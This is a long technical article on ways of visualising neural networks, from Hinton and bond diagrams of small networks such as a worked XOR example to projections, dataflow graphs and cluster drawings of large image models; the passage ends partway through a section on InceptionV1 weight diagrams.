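# Visualising neural networks: node-link diagrams, activation views, activation maximisation and decision-boundary maps

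## What there is to draw in a neural network

Neural network visualisation means making pictures of artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots. A neural network consists almost entirely of numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of them about how the network arrives at its answers. Researchers have drawn neural networks since at least the 1980s. In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro described animated drawings of small networks as they learned, and reported that the drawings had helped them find errors in their code and unexpected features of the learning process.

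A picture of a neural network can show its fixed parameters, the activations that a particular input produces, the input that most strongly activates some part of it, or how it divides all possible inputs into classes. People often call all of these "visualisation" without saying which they mean.

### Units, weights and training

The building block of a network is the unit, also called a neuron. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, splits the work of a unit into two stages. First, the unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. It then puts this sum, the total input, through a fixed function to get its activation, which it passes on to other units. In most networks, each unit also has a bias, a constant added to the total input.

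The classic function is the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.99995 at x = 10 and about 0.00005 at x = −10, so a unit with a strongly positive total input is nearly fully on and one with a strongly negative total input is nearly off. The bias sets how much weighted input is needed to switch the unit on. For example, a unit with five inputs might need to come on only when more than half of them are 1. Weights of 20 and a bias of −50 achieve this, because three inputs of 1 give a total of 10 and two give −10. When Wejchert and Tesauro trained a network on this "majority" problem, it learned a similar solution, with nearly equal positive weights offset by a large threshold (the bias with its sign reversed).

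Units are arranged in layers. Input units only hold the data, output units hold the answer, and units in any layers between them are called hidden units. Hinton's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, which each record whether a small area of the image contains ink, nine hidden units, and ten output units, one per digit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 2,394 weights (256 × 9 + 9 × 10).

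The weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program presents an example, compares the output with the desired output, and computes an error, which in Hinton's version is half the sum of the squared differences. It then changes each weight in proportion to the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Back-propagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network, whereas changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the error would take a separate trial for each weight. Hinton credits back-propagation to Paul Werbos around 1974, and he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

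The sweep begins at the output. For an output unit with activation y and desired value d, the error changes with the unit's total input at the rate (y − d) × y × (1 − y). Multiplying this rate by the activation arriving along a connection gives the rate at which the error changes with that connection's weight. To find the rate for a hidden unit's activation, one layer back, the program multiplies each output unit's rate by the weight connecting the hidden unit to it, then adds the products. The same calculation can then be repeated from the hidden unit.

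Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Once training stops they stay fixed, whatever input comes in.

### A network that computes XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two binary inputs and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is a popular small example because no single unit can compute it. A unit with inputs a and b, weights p and q, and bias c is more than half on exactly when pa + qb + c is positive. XOR would need c < 0, p + c > 0, q + c > 0 and p + q + c < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives p + q + 2c > 0. Because c is negative, p + q + c is larger than p + q + 2c and so also positive, which contradicts the last condition.

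Two hidden units are enough to get around this. With inputs a and b, hidden units h1 and h2, output y and the sigmoid s, one network that works is:

- h1 = s(20a + 20b − 10)
- h2 = s(20a + 20b − 30)
- y = s(20h1 − 20h2 − 10)

| a | b | total input to h1 | h1 | total input to h2 | h2 | total input to y | y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | −30 | 0.00000 | −9.999 | 0.00005 | 0 |
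| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | −10 | 0.00005 | 9.998 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | −10 | 0.00005 | 9.998 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1.00000 | 10 | 0.99995 | −9.999 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The unit h1 comes on when at least one input is 1 (logical OR), and h2 only when both are (logical AND). The output unit subtracts h2 from h1, so it comes on when exactly one input is 1. Both hidden units depend only on the sum a + b, so the rows for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical from the third column on, and nothing past the input layer distinguishes these two inputs.

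These are round numbers chosen by hand, and further training would hardly change them. For the input (0, 1), with desired output 1, the rate (y − d) × y × (1 − y) is about −0.000000002. The rate would be small even if the output were wrong. If the desired output were 0, the output would be about as wrong as it could be, but the rate would still be only 0.00005, because the sigmoid is almost flat that far from zero. This flatness slows training, and it is one reason many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) compared ReLUs with tanh, a close relative of the sigmoid, in a four-layer network learning to classify small photographs. The version with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster.

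### Four things a picture can show

The XOR network has nine parameters, made up of six weights (20, 20, 20, 20, 20 and −20) and three biases (−10, −30 and −10). A picture of the parameters needs no data. In Wejchert and Tesauro's bond diagram, for example, each unit is a circle and each weight is a triangle pointing to the unit it feeds.

A network has activations only when it is given an input. For the XOR network, they are the values in columns h1, h2 and y of the table, and each row would make a different picture. Hinton printed weights and activations side by side for the digit network. One half of the figure shows how active each unit is when the input is a handwritten 3, with the third output unit the most active. The other half has nine panels, one for each hidden unit, showing the unit's 256 incoming and 10 outgoing weights coloured by sign. If the input were a 7 instead, the first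 half would change but the panels would not.

A third option is to draw the input that makes a chosen unit's activation as large as possible. Activation maximisation searches for that input. If a and b may take any value from 0 to 1, h2 is largest at a = b = 1. For an image network, the input is an image, so a person can look at it without knowing any of the weights. The input need not resemble anything in the training data.

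Finally, one can ignore the network's internals and draw only the answer each input gets. Say that the XOR network assigns class 1 whenever y exceeds 0.5. Class 1 then fills a diagonal strip in the plane with axes a and b. The strip contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), and class 0 lies on either side. The edges of the strip are the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes.

A picture of one of these does not determine what the others look like. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with their weights and biases, changes a drawing of the weights but not the output for any input. The nine hidden units in Hinton's network can be ordered in 362,880 ways without changing its output. Two weight drawings that look different may therefore belong to networks that do the same thing, and a drawing of the decision boundary does not show which ordering the network uses.

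### Flattening many dimensions into two

The XOR network's strip fits on paper because the network has two inputs. The digit network has 256, so each of its inputs is a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and its nine hidden activations are a point in a space of nine. To draw such points people use a projection, a mapping of high-dimensional points to two dimensions. (Decision maps, which colour a flat picture by class, also need a way back from the picture to full inputs.)

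No projection can preserve everything about how a set of points is arranged. For example, four points can all be the same distance from each other in three-dimensional space, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but only three can on a flat page. This maximum keeps rising as dimensions are added. Projection methods differ in which properties of the arrangement they preserve and which they lose.

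Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line through the centre of the data along which the points have the greatest variance, then the line at right angles to it along which they vary most, and uses positions along these two lines as coordinates. Hinton describes principal components as variation that many input units share, which is why a few of them are often enough to reconstruct the input quite well.

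PCA chooses directions by the variance of the data, though, and takes no account of how the network uses them. The hidden layer of the XOR network is an example. Rounded to whole numbers, the four inputs give the points (h1, h2) = (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The direction of greatest variance is h1 + h2, with two thirds of the total; h1 − h2 has the remaining third. A plot of the first direction alone would put the two class-0 inputs at opposite ends of a line and the class-1 inputs in the middle. But the output unit has weights of 20 and −20, so it depends only on h1 − h2, which this plot leaves out.

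The other two common methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, not to preserve the remaining distances. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains them with a physical analogy in which the points move about the plane, neighbours attract each other, and all points repel each other. UMAP uses stronger attraction, so its clusters are tighter.

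The distance between two clusters in such a picture is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the groups really are. According to *FUnc-SNE* (2025), both methods discard the largest-scale structure to show finer clusters. The same paper describes how measuring closeness differently in the original space and in the picture stretches distances. This widens the gaps between clusters and can break a continuous surface of points into separate islands.

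The evidence is mixed on whether points that are neighbours in a projection are also neighbours in the original data. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) cites three proofs that t-SNE displays the clusters in data when they are sufficiently distinct. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites work by Chari and Pachter on single-cell genetic data, in which t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters. It also cites a theoretical result that any method restricted to a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all datasets. Linear methods can mislead too. *Compressibility Barriers* notes that classical multidimensional scaling, which gives the same picture as PCA when it starts from ordinary straight-line distances, tends to destroy structure and produce artefacts when forced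 into very few dimensions. A cluster in a projection is a reason to examine the original data, but it is weak evidence until someone has done so.

### From thirty weights to trillions

On an IBM workstation, Wejchert and Tesauro could interact with their drawings in real time only if the network was very small, typically up to about 30 weights. They ran larger networks on a more powerful graphics machine and hoped to reach thousands of units and tens of thousands of weights.

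AlexNet, the image network that Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012, has 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, and takes 150,528 numbers as input (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Its parameters are spread very unevenly across its layers. The early layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. The first layer has 96 grids of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, so about a quarter of a million units share fewer than 35,000 weights. Near the output, two neighbouring layers of 4,096 units each are fully connected, which takes nearly 17 million weights.

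Language models have since become much larger. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. A year later, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gave 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (November 2026) called Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the largest open model in the world by parameter count. Such models use only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K3 has 896 subnetworks called experts and selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it processes each token with about 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. Even a drawing limited to the weights in use would have to change from token to token.

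A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels. At one pixel per parameter, the XOR network takes up nine pixels, AlexNet a little over seven screens, and Kimi K3 some 338,000 screens. Size limits drawings of the weights most. AlexNet's activations for one photograph come to 650,000 values, which would fit on a single screen. An image that maximises one AlexNet unit has 224 × 224 pixels regardless of the number of weights, although there are 650,000 units to choose from.

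## Drawing the weights of a small network

The XOR network has only nine parameters, all of which fit on a page, so if a drawing of it is hard to read, lack of space is not the cause. The usual ways of drawing weights date from the 1980s and differ mainly in whether they include lines between the units.

### Hinton diagrams

In a Hinton diagram, each weight is a square instead of a line. The square's area is proportional to the weight's absolute value, and its shade shows the weight's sign. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, used white for positive weights and black for negative ones. He also treated each bias as the weight on a connection from an extra unit whose output is always 1, so a bias can have a square like any other weight.

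SNNS's *Weight Display*, a 1995 manual page for the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, describes a grid with the sending units along the top and the receiving units down the left side. With a column added for the biases, the XOR network looks like this:

| to / from | a | b | h1 | h2 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 20 | 20 | | | −10 |
| h2 | 20 | 20 | | | −30 |
| y | | | 20 | −20 | −10 |

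The diagram shows each number as a square. A solid black square can mean a positive weight in one publication and a negative weight in another, so the reader needs the key. SNNS, for example, draws positive weights as filled squares and negative ones as empty frames.

The square for −30 has three times the area of the square for −10 but is only 1.7 times as wide, so a reader who compares widths will underestimate the difference. *NVIS* (Streeter, 2000), an undergraduate project report on a visualisation tool of the same name, criticises Hinton diagrams partly because people judge areas less accurately than lengths or angles. By contrast, *why hinton*, a guide written for an R package that draws these diagrams, argues that people perceive differences in area before they pay conscious attention. That would explain why the largest squares stand out, but it is weaker evidence that people can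 judge how much larger they are.

Streeter also criticises the layout of Hinton diagrams, which makes it easy to see what one unit does but hard to see how the units work together. The grid above contains every connection, since a square's row and column identify the two units it connects. But to follow a signal from a to y, a reader has to go down column a to the rows for h1 and h2, then find the columns for h1 and h2, and go down those to the row for y. Networks with more layers require more of these jumps from rows to columns.

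Some early versions kept more of the network's layout. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, drew a network of ten units, in which two groups of four had to learn a shared code through two hidden units. Each unit is drawn as a small map of the entire network. The square at each position in the map shows the weight between the unit being drawn and the unit at that position, and the square at the drawn unit's own position shows its bias. Signals in a Boltzmann machine travel both ways along a connection, so each of the 28 connections appears twice, once in the map of each unit it joins. The weights form a binary code, in which each unit in a group corresponds to a different on/off combination of the hidden units, and its counterpart in the other group corresponds to the same combination. The unit whose combination is "both off" has a positive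 bias to make up for the missing input.

In *Separating Figure from Ground with a Boltzmann Machine*, Sejnowski and Hinton also shaded the units at the far end of each connection instead of drawing lines. The same pattern of connections repeated across their network, so they needed to draw only one unit of each kind.

The order of the squares can make a unit's role visible. Hinton trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. For each of six hidden units, he drew the 24 weights from these people in two rows, with every Italian directly below the English person in the same position in the tree. One unit encoded nationality, another the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The input didn't encode any of these features, because each person had a separate input unit. Hinton also made the weights tend to shrink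 towards zero during training unless the error kept them large, so the area of a square indicated how useful the weight was. The diagram worked well partly because he knew which person each input represented and could arrange the squares to match.

### Bond diagrams and the symmetry network

Wejchert and Tesauro objected that a Hinton diagram may be only indirectly related to the structure of the network. Their bond diagram draws each unit as a circle at its position in the network, with an area proportional to the unit's threshold. Each weight is a triangle whose length is proportional to the weight or, if the user prefers, to its rate of change. Positive weights are red and negative ones blue. For the XOR network, the four triangles from the inputs to the hidden units would all be red and equally long. Only the circles would show that the two hidden units respond differently to the same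 inputs, since h2's circle would have three times the area of h1's.

Wejchert and Tesauro used the diagram to watch a network learn to recognise symmetric patterns, which read the same from both ends, such as 101101. The network had six inputs, two hidden units and one output, and with only 14 weights it was small enough for their workstation to animate in real time.

They began with an easier version, in which every pattern was either perfectly symmetric or perfectly antisymmetric. Comparing one pair of opposite inputs is enough to solve it, and the network learned to do that. On the full task, the same arrangement of weights appeared on all three pairs, at different strengths. In the network they drew, the outermost pair had the strongest weights and the others had progressively weaker ones. Which pair was strongest depended on the random starting weights.

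The strengths are unequal because, with equal weights on all pairs of inputs, a mismatch in one pair could cancel a mismatch in another, and the network could classify an asymmetric pattern as symmetric. cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection* reproduces the same task as set by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The two weights of each pair have opposite signs, and the sizes of the three pairs are in the ratio 1:2:4. If the two inputs of a pair are equal, their contributions cancel, so a symmetric pattern gives a weighted sum of zero. For any pattern, let d1, d2 and d3 be the differences within the pairs, each −1, 0 or 1. The weighted sum is then proportional to d1 + 2d2 + 4d3. This is zero only if all three differences are zero, because 4 is more than 1 + 2 and 2 is more than 1.

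The animations also let Wejchert and Tesauro see the order in which the solution formed, which a drawing of the finished network does not show. The weights into the hidden units settled on their signs early in training and on their relative sizes later.

To follow training more closely, Wejchert and Tesauro made a trajectory diagram for each hidden unit. It draws the unit's six incoming weights as arrows from a centre and marks the point reached by adding them together. As training continues, these points form a path. Many different sets of weights lead to the same point, so the diagram is useful mainly for comparing paths. In successful runs, the two hidden units ended with either identical or opposite weights. In unsuccessful runs, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other diverged early, because its weights had the wrong signs and the learning algorithm could not correct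 them. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the weights in the right directions.

Both successful outcomes make sense. A sigmoid's output only rises as its total input rises, so one hidden unit cannot distinguish a sum of zero from sums on either side. Two units with opposite weights can, if one comes on when the sum is clearly positive, the other comes on when it is clearly negative, and the output is on only when both are off. Two units with identical weights can also do it if their biases differ. One comes on just below zero and the other just above, and the output is on only when the first is on and the second is off. The XOR network uses h1 and h2 in this way.

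### Biases, activations and crossing lines

*Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992) surveys Hinton, bond and trajectory diagrams, along with hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots, which show how a unit divides up its possible inputs. Craven and Shavlik's own research was on networks whose connections and starting weights come from a set of approximately correct rules. They found these easier to interpret than ordinary networks because a person can relate the picture to the rules. Hinton's family-tree network had a similar advantage because the viewer already knew what some of its parts stood for.

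Streeter grants that bond diagrams show how the units are connected, but points out that they omit activations, so a reader cannot see the network solve, or fail to solve, a particular case. Streeter also notes that they use area for biases and length for weights, which makes the two hard to compare. In the XOR network, a reader needs this comparison to see that h2 requires both inputs, because one weight of 20 does not outweigh a bias of −30 but two do.

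Several commercial and shareware programs of the late 1990s had partial remedies. QwikNet drew each bias like a weight, as a line from an extra node, which added more lines. EasyNN used line thickness to show the size of a weight and put small bar charts of the input, activation, bias and error inside each node. Streeter liked EasyNN best of all the programs reviewed, but noted that thick lines soon hide each other and that every node has to be large enough to hold its bars. These additions all take up space that a larger network would need.

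Streeter's own prototype drew Hopfield networks, in which every unit connects to every other. The nodes sit on a circle. The brightness of a line shows the strength of the weight, its colour shows the direction (clockwise or anticlockwise), and a white disc inside each node shows its activation. After a version with 15 nodes, Streeter tried 30 and 60 to illustrate the problem of scale. With 15 nodes there are 105 pairs to connect, with 30 there are 435, and with 60 there are 1,770. Streeter did not test how well people could read the drawings, but they get crowded quickly because doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the lines. Networks in use were already much larger. Hinton's 1989 survey includes one for reading English text aloud, with 309 units and 18,629 connections.

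The later version of the tool presented in *NVIS* (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, 2001) had a compact matrix next to the node-link drawing. The paper's example was a network that determines the parity of a four-bit number, which is XOR extended to four inputs. In a matrix, every weight has its own cell and no lines cross, so adding one was partly a return to the grid.

### Garson's formula

Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, had a different objection to the NVIS drawings. The tool drew each weight as it was, but a large weight into a hidden unit has little effect if the weight out of that unit is small. One remedy is to combine the weights along each path from input to output into a single score per input. Tzeng and Ma adapted a formula that David Garson had published in 1991. For m inputs, n hidden units and an output o, they give it as follows:

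1. Multiply the two weights on the path from input i through hidden unit j to the output: c_ijo = w_ij × w_jo.
2. Take the absolute value, and divide it by the total for all the inputs to the same hidden unit: r_ijo = |c_ijo| / (|c_1jo| + … + |c_mjo|).
3. Add the shares of input i over all hidden units: S_i = r_i1o + … + r_ino.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs to get the relative importance: RI_i = S_i / (S_1 + … + S_m).

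For the XOR network, the paths from a and b both have the product 400 through h1 and −400 through h2, so each input gets half of each hidden unit. Each input's shares sum to 1, which gives it an importance of 50%. This is reasonable, since XOR is symmetric in its inputs, but AND and OR networks with equal weights on the two inputs would also get 50% and 50%. The formula also leaves out the biases. If the biases of h1 and h2 are exchanged, h1 computes AND and h2 computes OR. The total input to the output unit is then never above about −10, so the network outputs 0 for every input, yet a and b still have an importance of 50% each. A drawing of the six weights without biases would be the same for both networks.

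The version printed by Tzeng and Ma has a further problem. In step 2, the weight w_jo is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out and leaves |w_ij| / (|w_1j| + … + |w_mj|). The weight from the hidden unit to the output therefore has no influence on the result, although the multiplication was meant to account for it. Suppose that one hidden unit has weights of 9 from a and 1 from b and an output weight of 10, while another has weights of 1 from a and 9 from b and an output weight of 0.1. The formula gives a and b 50% each. Adding up the absolute products without the division in step 2 gives 89% to a, which is much closer to what reaches the output.

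Using absolute values also has a drawback, because the result does not show whether an input raises or lowers the output. An alternative from the ecologist Julian Olden keeps the signs and adds up the products. The R package NeuralNetTools offers both methods. According to its documentation on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, Garson's method can mislead when paths of opposite sign cancel. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested these and other methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true ranking of the inputs. The signed sum reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, and the other methods reached between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's formula, the one ecologists used most, came last.

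The signed sum can be misleading for XOR. For input a it is 20 × 20 + 20 × (−20) = 0, and for b it is the same. The sum is zero because a has no consistent effect on the output. Raising a from 0 to 1 switches the output on if b is 0 and off if b is 1. But a reader who took 0 to mean "unimportant" would wrongly conclude that the network ignores both inputs.

### Combining the weights with data

Tzeng and Ma's main idea was to draw the network together with the data passing through it. One of their networks sorts the voxels of an MRI scan of a head (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) into brain and other material. Its 11 inputs are the voxel's value, the gradient (how sharply the values change around it), the values of its six neighbours, and its three coordinates. The user selects a voxel, and the drawing shows which inputs matter for it, so the picture can change from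 voxel to voxel even though the weights stay the same. For a voxel outside the brain, the thick lines came from its position and value. For a voxel inside the brain, they came from nearly every input except the gradient.

The user can also select a whole region, in which case the tool works from the average of the selected data and colours each input node by its mean and standard deviation. Tzeng and Ma point out that an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence as an input with large values, so weights alone exaggerate its importance. The correction, as printed, divides each weight by the input's mean, which would make the exaggeration worse. An input that averages 0.1 and has a weight of 10 contributes as much as one that averages 1 and has a weight of 1. Multiplying weight by mean gives 1 for both, while dividing gives 100 and 1. Either the text contains an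 error or the node sizes favour inputs with small values.

Tzeng and Ma tested one of their drawings without relying on the formula. In the drawing of a brain classifier with 20 hidden units, the lines from the voxel's own value and its gradient were too weak to appear. They then trained networks on different sets of inputs and compared the errors. When networks had only the value and gradient, the error levelled off at a high level. Leaving these two out made almost no difference, as long as the neighbours and position remained. The drawing had therefore identified the right inputs for this network. With a small hidden layer, the value and gradient mattered more than the neighbours, apparently because a small network could not compute the same information from the neighbours. The importance of an input in such a drawing applies only to the trained network shown and may differ in another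 network that does the same task.

For hidden units, the tool feeds in the mean of the selected data and sizes each unit by its share of the total hidden activation. In a network that located the boundaries between materials, Tzeng and Ma removed the four units that looked least important. The cost of classification fell by 15%, and the result differed from the original by about 0.5%. (This compares the smaller network with the full one, so it does not show whether either was more accurate.)

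Removing units in the same way would break the XOR network. The mean of its four inputs is (0.5, 0.5), which gives h1 a total input of 10 and h2 a total input of −10, counting the biases. Their activations are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so h2 would look like a unit to remove. Without it the network computes OR, and gets (1, 1) wrong. Tzeng and Ma note that using the mean assumes the selected data are similar, and they show the standard deviation so that a user can check. The four XOR inputs violate this assumption. A unit that matters only in one region of the data will barely show up in an average over all of it.

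The largest example was a spam filter trained on 400 emails, 117 of them spam. It had 82 inputs, one per term, and 100 hidden units, so the first layer alone had 8,200 lines. Some differences in node size were still visible in the drawing. The nodes for "free" and "need" were large, and the node for "information" was very small because that word was about equally common in both kinds of email. "Http" occurred in almost all the spam, but it was also common in ordinary email, so its node was smaller than the one for "free".

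All of this information was in the input nodes. Tzeng and Ma found the rest of the diagram too cluttered to study, so they made a second panel without lines, which orders the input nodes from left to right by how common each term is in spam. This panel is easy to read, but it leaves out the hidden units and so doesn't show how the network combines words.

### Different drawings of the same network

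The XOR network's weights can be changed so that its diagram looks quite different but the network computes the same function. Suppose the sign of every weight and bias into h1 is reversed. Because a sigmoid satisfies s(−x) = 1 − s(x), the new activation of h1 is 1 minus the old one, and h1 now comes on when neither input is 1. Changing its output weight from 20 to −20 and the output bias from −10 to 10 compensates for this. If h1 stands for the old activation, the total input to y is now −20(1 − h1) − 20h2 + 10, which equals the original 20h1 − 20h2 − 10. The output is therefore the same for every input, including those between 0 and 1.

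The table compares this network with the original and with a third that works on a different principle. In the third network, h1 turns on when a is 1 and b is 0, h2 turns on when b is 1 and a is 0, and y turns on when either hidden unit is on.

| | original | h1 reversed | another principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to h1 | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| b to h1 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| bias of h1 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
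| a to h2 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| b to h2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| bias of h2 | −30 | −30 | −10 |
| h1 to y | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| h2 to y | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| bias of y | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| y at the four XOR inputs | correct | correct | correct |
| y at (0.5, 0.5) | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |

Each of the two new networks differs from the original in the signs of three of its six weights, so in a drawing with coloured lines both would look about equally different from it. But one computes the same function as the original, and the other gives the opposite answer at (0.5, 0.5). Garson's formula does not distinguish the three networks, because it gives 50% to each input in all of them. Nor does the signed sum, which is always 0.

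Wejchert and Tesauro probably saw a case of this. Their hidden units ended with either identical or opposite weights, and reversing one unit as just described turns an identical pair into an opposite pair without changing the network's output. Some of their runs that looked different may have reached the same solution.

Each sigmoid hidden unit can be reversed independently of the others, which doubles the number of equivalent drawings. The nine hidden units of Hinton's digit network can be ordered in 362,880 ways and reversed in 512 combinations, giving about 186 million drawings. ReLU units cannot be reversed like this, but multiplying all the weights and the bias into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The thickness of a single line therefore means little without the lines on the other side of the unit.

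A convention can remove some of this variety, for example by reversing every sigmoid unit that has a positive bias and then sorting the units by the size of their biases. Networks that solve the problem in different ways will still look different, and Hinton notes that there are typically very many qualitatively different perfect solutions.

Weight drawings have problems that more space would not solve, and even the XOR network, with only six lines, has them. An unlimited screen would deal with the crossing lines in the spam filter's diagram by giving each of the 8,200 first-layer weights a clear space, with room left for the biases and for bars in every node. But to know whether a given email switches on a hidden unit, a reader would still have to multiply each of its 82 weights by the matching input and add up the results, then start again for the next email. The extra space also wouldn't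 show whether two drawings represent the same function, or what an unlabelled hidden unit stands for.

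## Node-link graphs of large networks

People still draw networks with billions of weights as nodes and lines, but a node may now stand for a whole operation, a cluster of similar units, or a pattern that a second network has learned to detect. The lines then no longer stand for single weights. Other drawings show only a few of the original units. Researchers have also trained networks with so few connections that the part responsible for a simple task can be drawn on one page.

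### Drawing operations instead of units

A program written with TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, produces a dataflow graph. Its nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and its lines are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) presents the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which draws this graph. The core of the XOR network would be six operations. The hidden layer needs a matrix multiplication, an addition for the biases and a sigmoid, and the output layer needs the same three. A layer of 4,096 units needs the same three operations as a layer of two, so the size of the drawing does not depend on the number of weights.

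Dataflow graphs get cluttered all the same, because they also contain operations that set starting values, log data, compute weight changes and save the network. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues show that a standard layout program makes a tangle even of a model that only computes WX + B. Their tool simplifies the graph first:

1. It takes out constants and logging operations. Each of these connects to only one other operation, so the paths between the remaining nodes stay the same.
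2. It groups operations by name. Programmers can give operations names that work like folder paths, and the tool turns each folder into a box that the user can open.
3. It merges all the lines between two boxes into one. This reduces crossings, and the tool can arrange the inside of each box separately, so the layout stays stable when a user opens one.
4. It moves operations that connect to almost everything, such as those that save the network, to the side of the drawing. Small icons mark where their lines would have gone, and users can put the operations back.

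Users at Google reported using the graph to check that their code had built the network they intended. Many repeatedly renamed operations until the graph matched their idea of the model. The boxes therefore reflect how a programmer thinks about the network, not what the network learned in training.

The dataflow graph covers the whole network and holds for every input, but it contains no weight values. The XOR network, the version with exchanged biases that always outputs 0, and the network before training all have the same graph. The graph comes directly from the program and implies nothing about what the layers have learned, so there is nothing to check with an intervention.

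Even this kind of drawing works less well for larger models. Google Research's *Model Explorer*, which describes a later tool of the same name, attributes this to layout algorithms that slow down sharply as nodes are added and to a drawing format unsuited to so many objects. The newer tool keeps the nested boxes and starts from the outermost ones.

### Clustering units and bundling lines

A drawing can also keep the learned weights and merge units that behave alike, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) did with their tool CNNVis in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their main example was a network with ten convolutional layers and about a million parameters, trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes.

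CNNVis first groups the layers, starting a new group after each pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the image, usually by keeping the largest value in each small area). Within a layer, it computes each unit's average activation for each class (ten here) and clusters units with similar sets of averages. Each cluster becomes a box showing either the image patches that activate its units most, with larger patches for more important units, or a grid of the average activations.

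In the first version, every connection was a curve, and the experts testing the tool complained of clutter. Bundling nearby curves looked tidier but did not help the experts, because the bundles mixed strong and weak weights. The final version averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately. It then finds sets of input clusters with similarly strong connections to the same set of output clusters, and draws each set's connections as one bundle. Weaker connections stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

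The averages have to be separate because positive and negative weights can cancel. If h1 and h2 in the XOR network were in one cluster, their weights of 20 and −20 to the output would average to zero, and the line would make them look unconnected to it.

An arbitrary choice of sign determines whether CNNVis puts the two units in one cluster. In the original network, h1 averages 0.5 on class 0 and 1 on class 1, while h2 averages 0.5 and 0. Reversing h1 leaves the network's function unchanged but gives both units averages of 0.5 and 0. CNNVis would then cluster them together, although h1 now activates only for (0, 0) and h2 only for (1, 1). Averaging by class hides differences in which members of a class each unit responds to.

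Liu and colleagues developed CNNVis with six experts, three of whom were co-authors, and evaluated it in case studies with them. In one, a network had stopped learning. When an expert coloured the lines by how much the weights were changing, most were barely visible. Colouring them by weight instead showed that the great majority were negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer that multiplies them by mostly negative weights gets mostly negative totals, which its own ReLUs turn into zeros. The weights into a unit that always outputs zero stop changing, which explained why the network had stopped learning.

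The expert added batch normalisation, which rescales the totals before they reach the ReLUs. The network then trained successfully, with an error of 9.43%. This fits the diagnosis but is a weak test of it, because Liu and colleagues describe normalisation as a general way to speed up training and avoid getting stuck. Restarting without normalisation, from weights that were less often negative, would have been a more specific test.

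CNNVis shows the whole network, but as averages over a dataset. In another case study, doubling the number of convolutional layers to 20 raised the error from 11.33% to 14.77%. The drawing showed several consecutive layers with almost entirely positive weights. ReLUs leave positive inputs unchanged, so these layers were close to linear, and a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. A drawing of individual units would have contained the same information, but a viewer would probably not have found it among a million weights.

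### Selecting a few units and the weights between them

Averages don't help much in understanding how one particular unit works. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) drew the actual weights between a few units of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Weights between hidden layers are hard to interpret because the units they connect have no names, so Voss and colleagues labelled each end of a connection with a feature visualisation, an image made by activation maximisation.

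In a convolutional layer, the weights between two kinds of unit form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. A diagram can show this grid in colour between the images that represent the two units, so that readers can see where in its field of view one unit responds to the pattern that excites the other. A unit that responds to cars, for example, has higher weights for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part.

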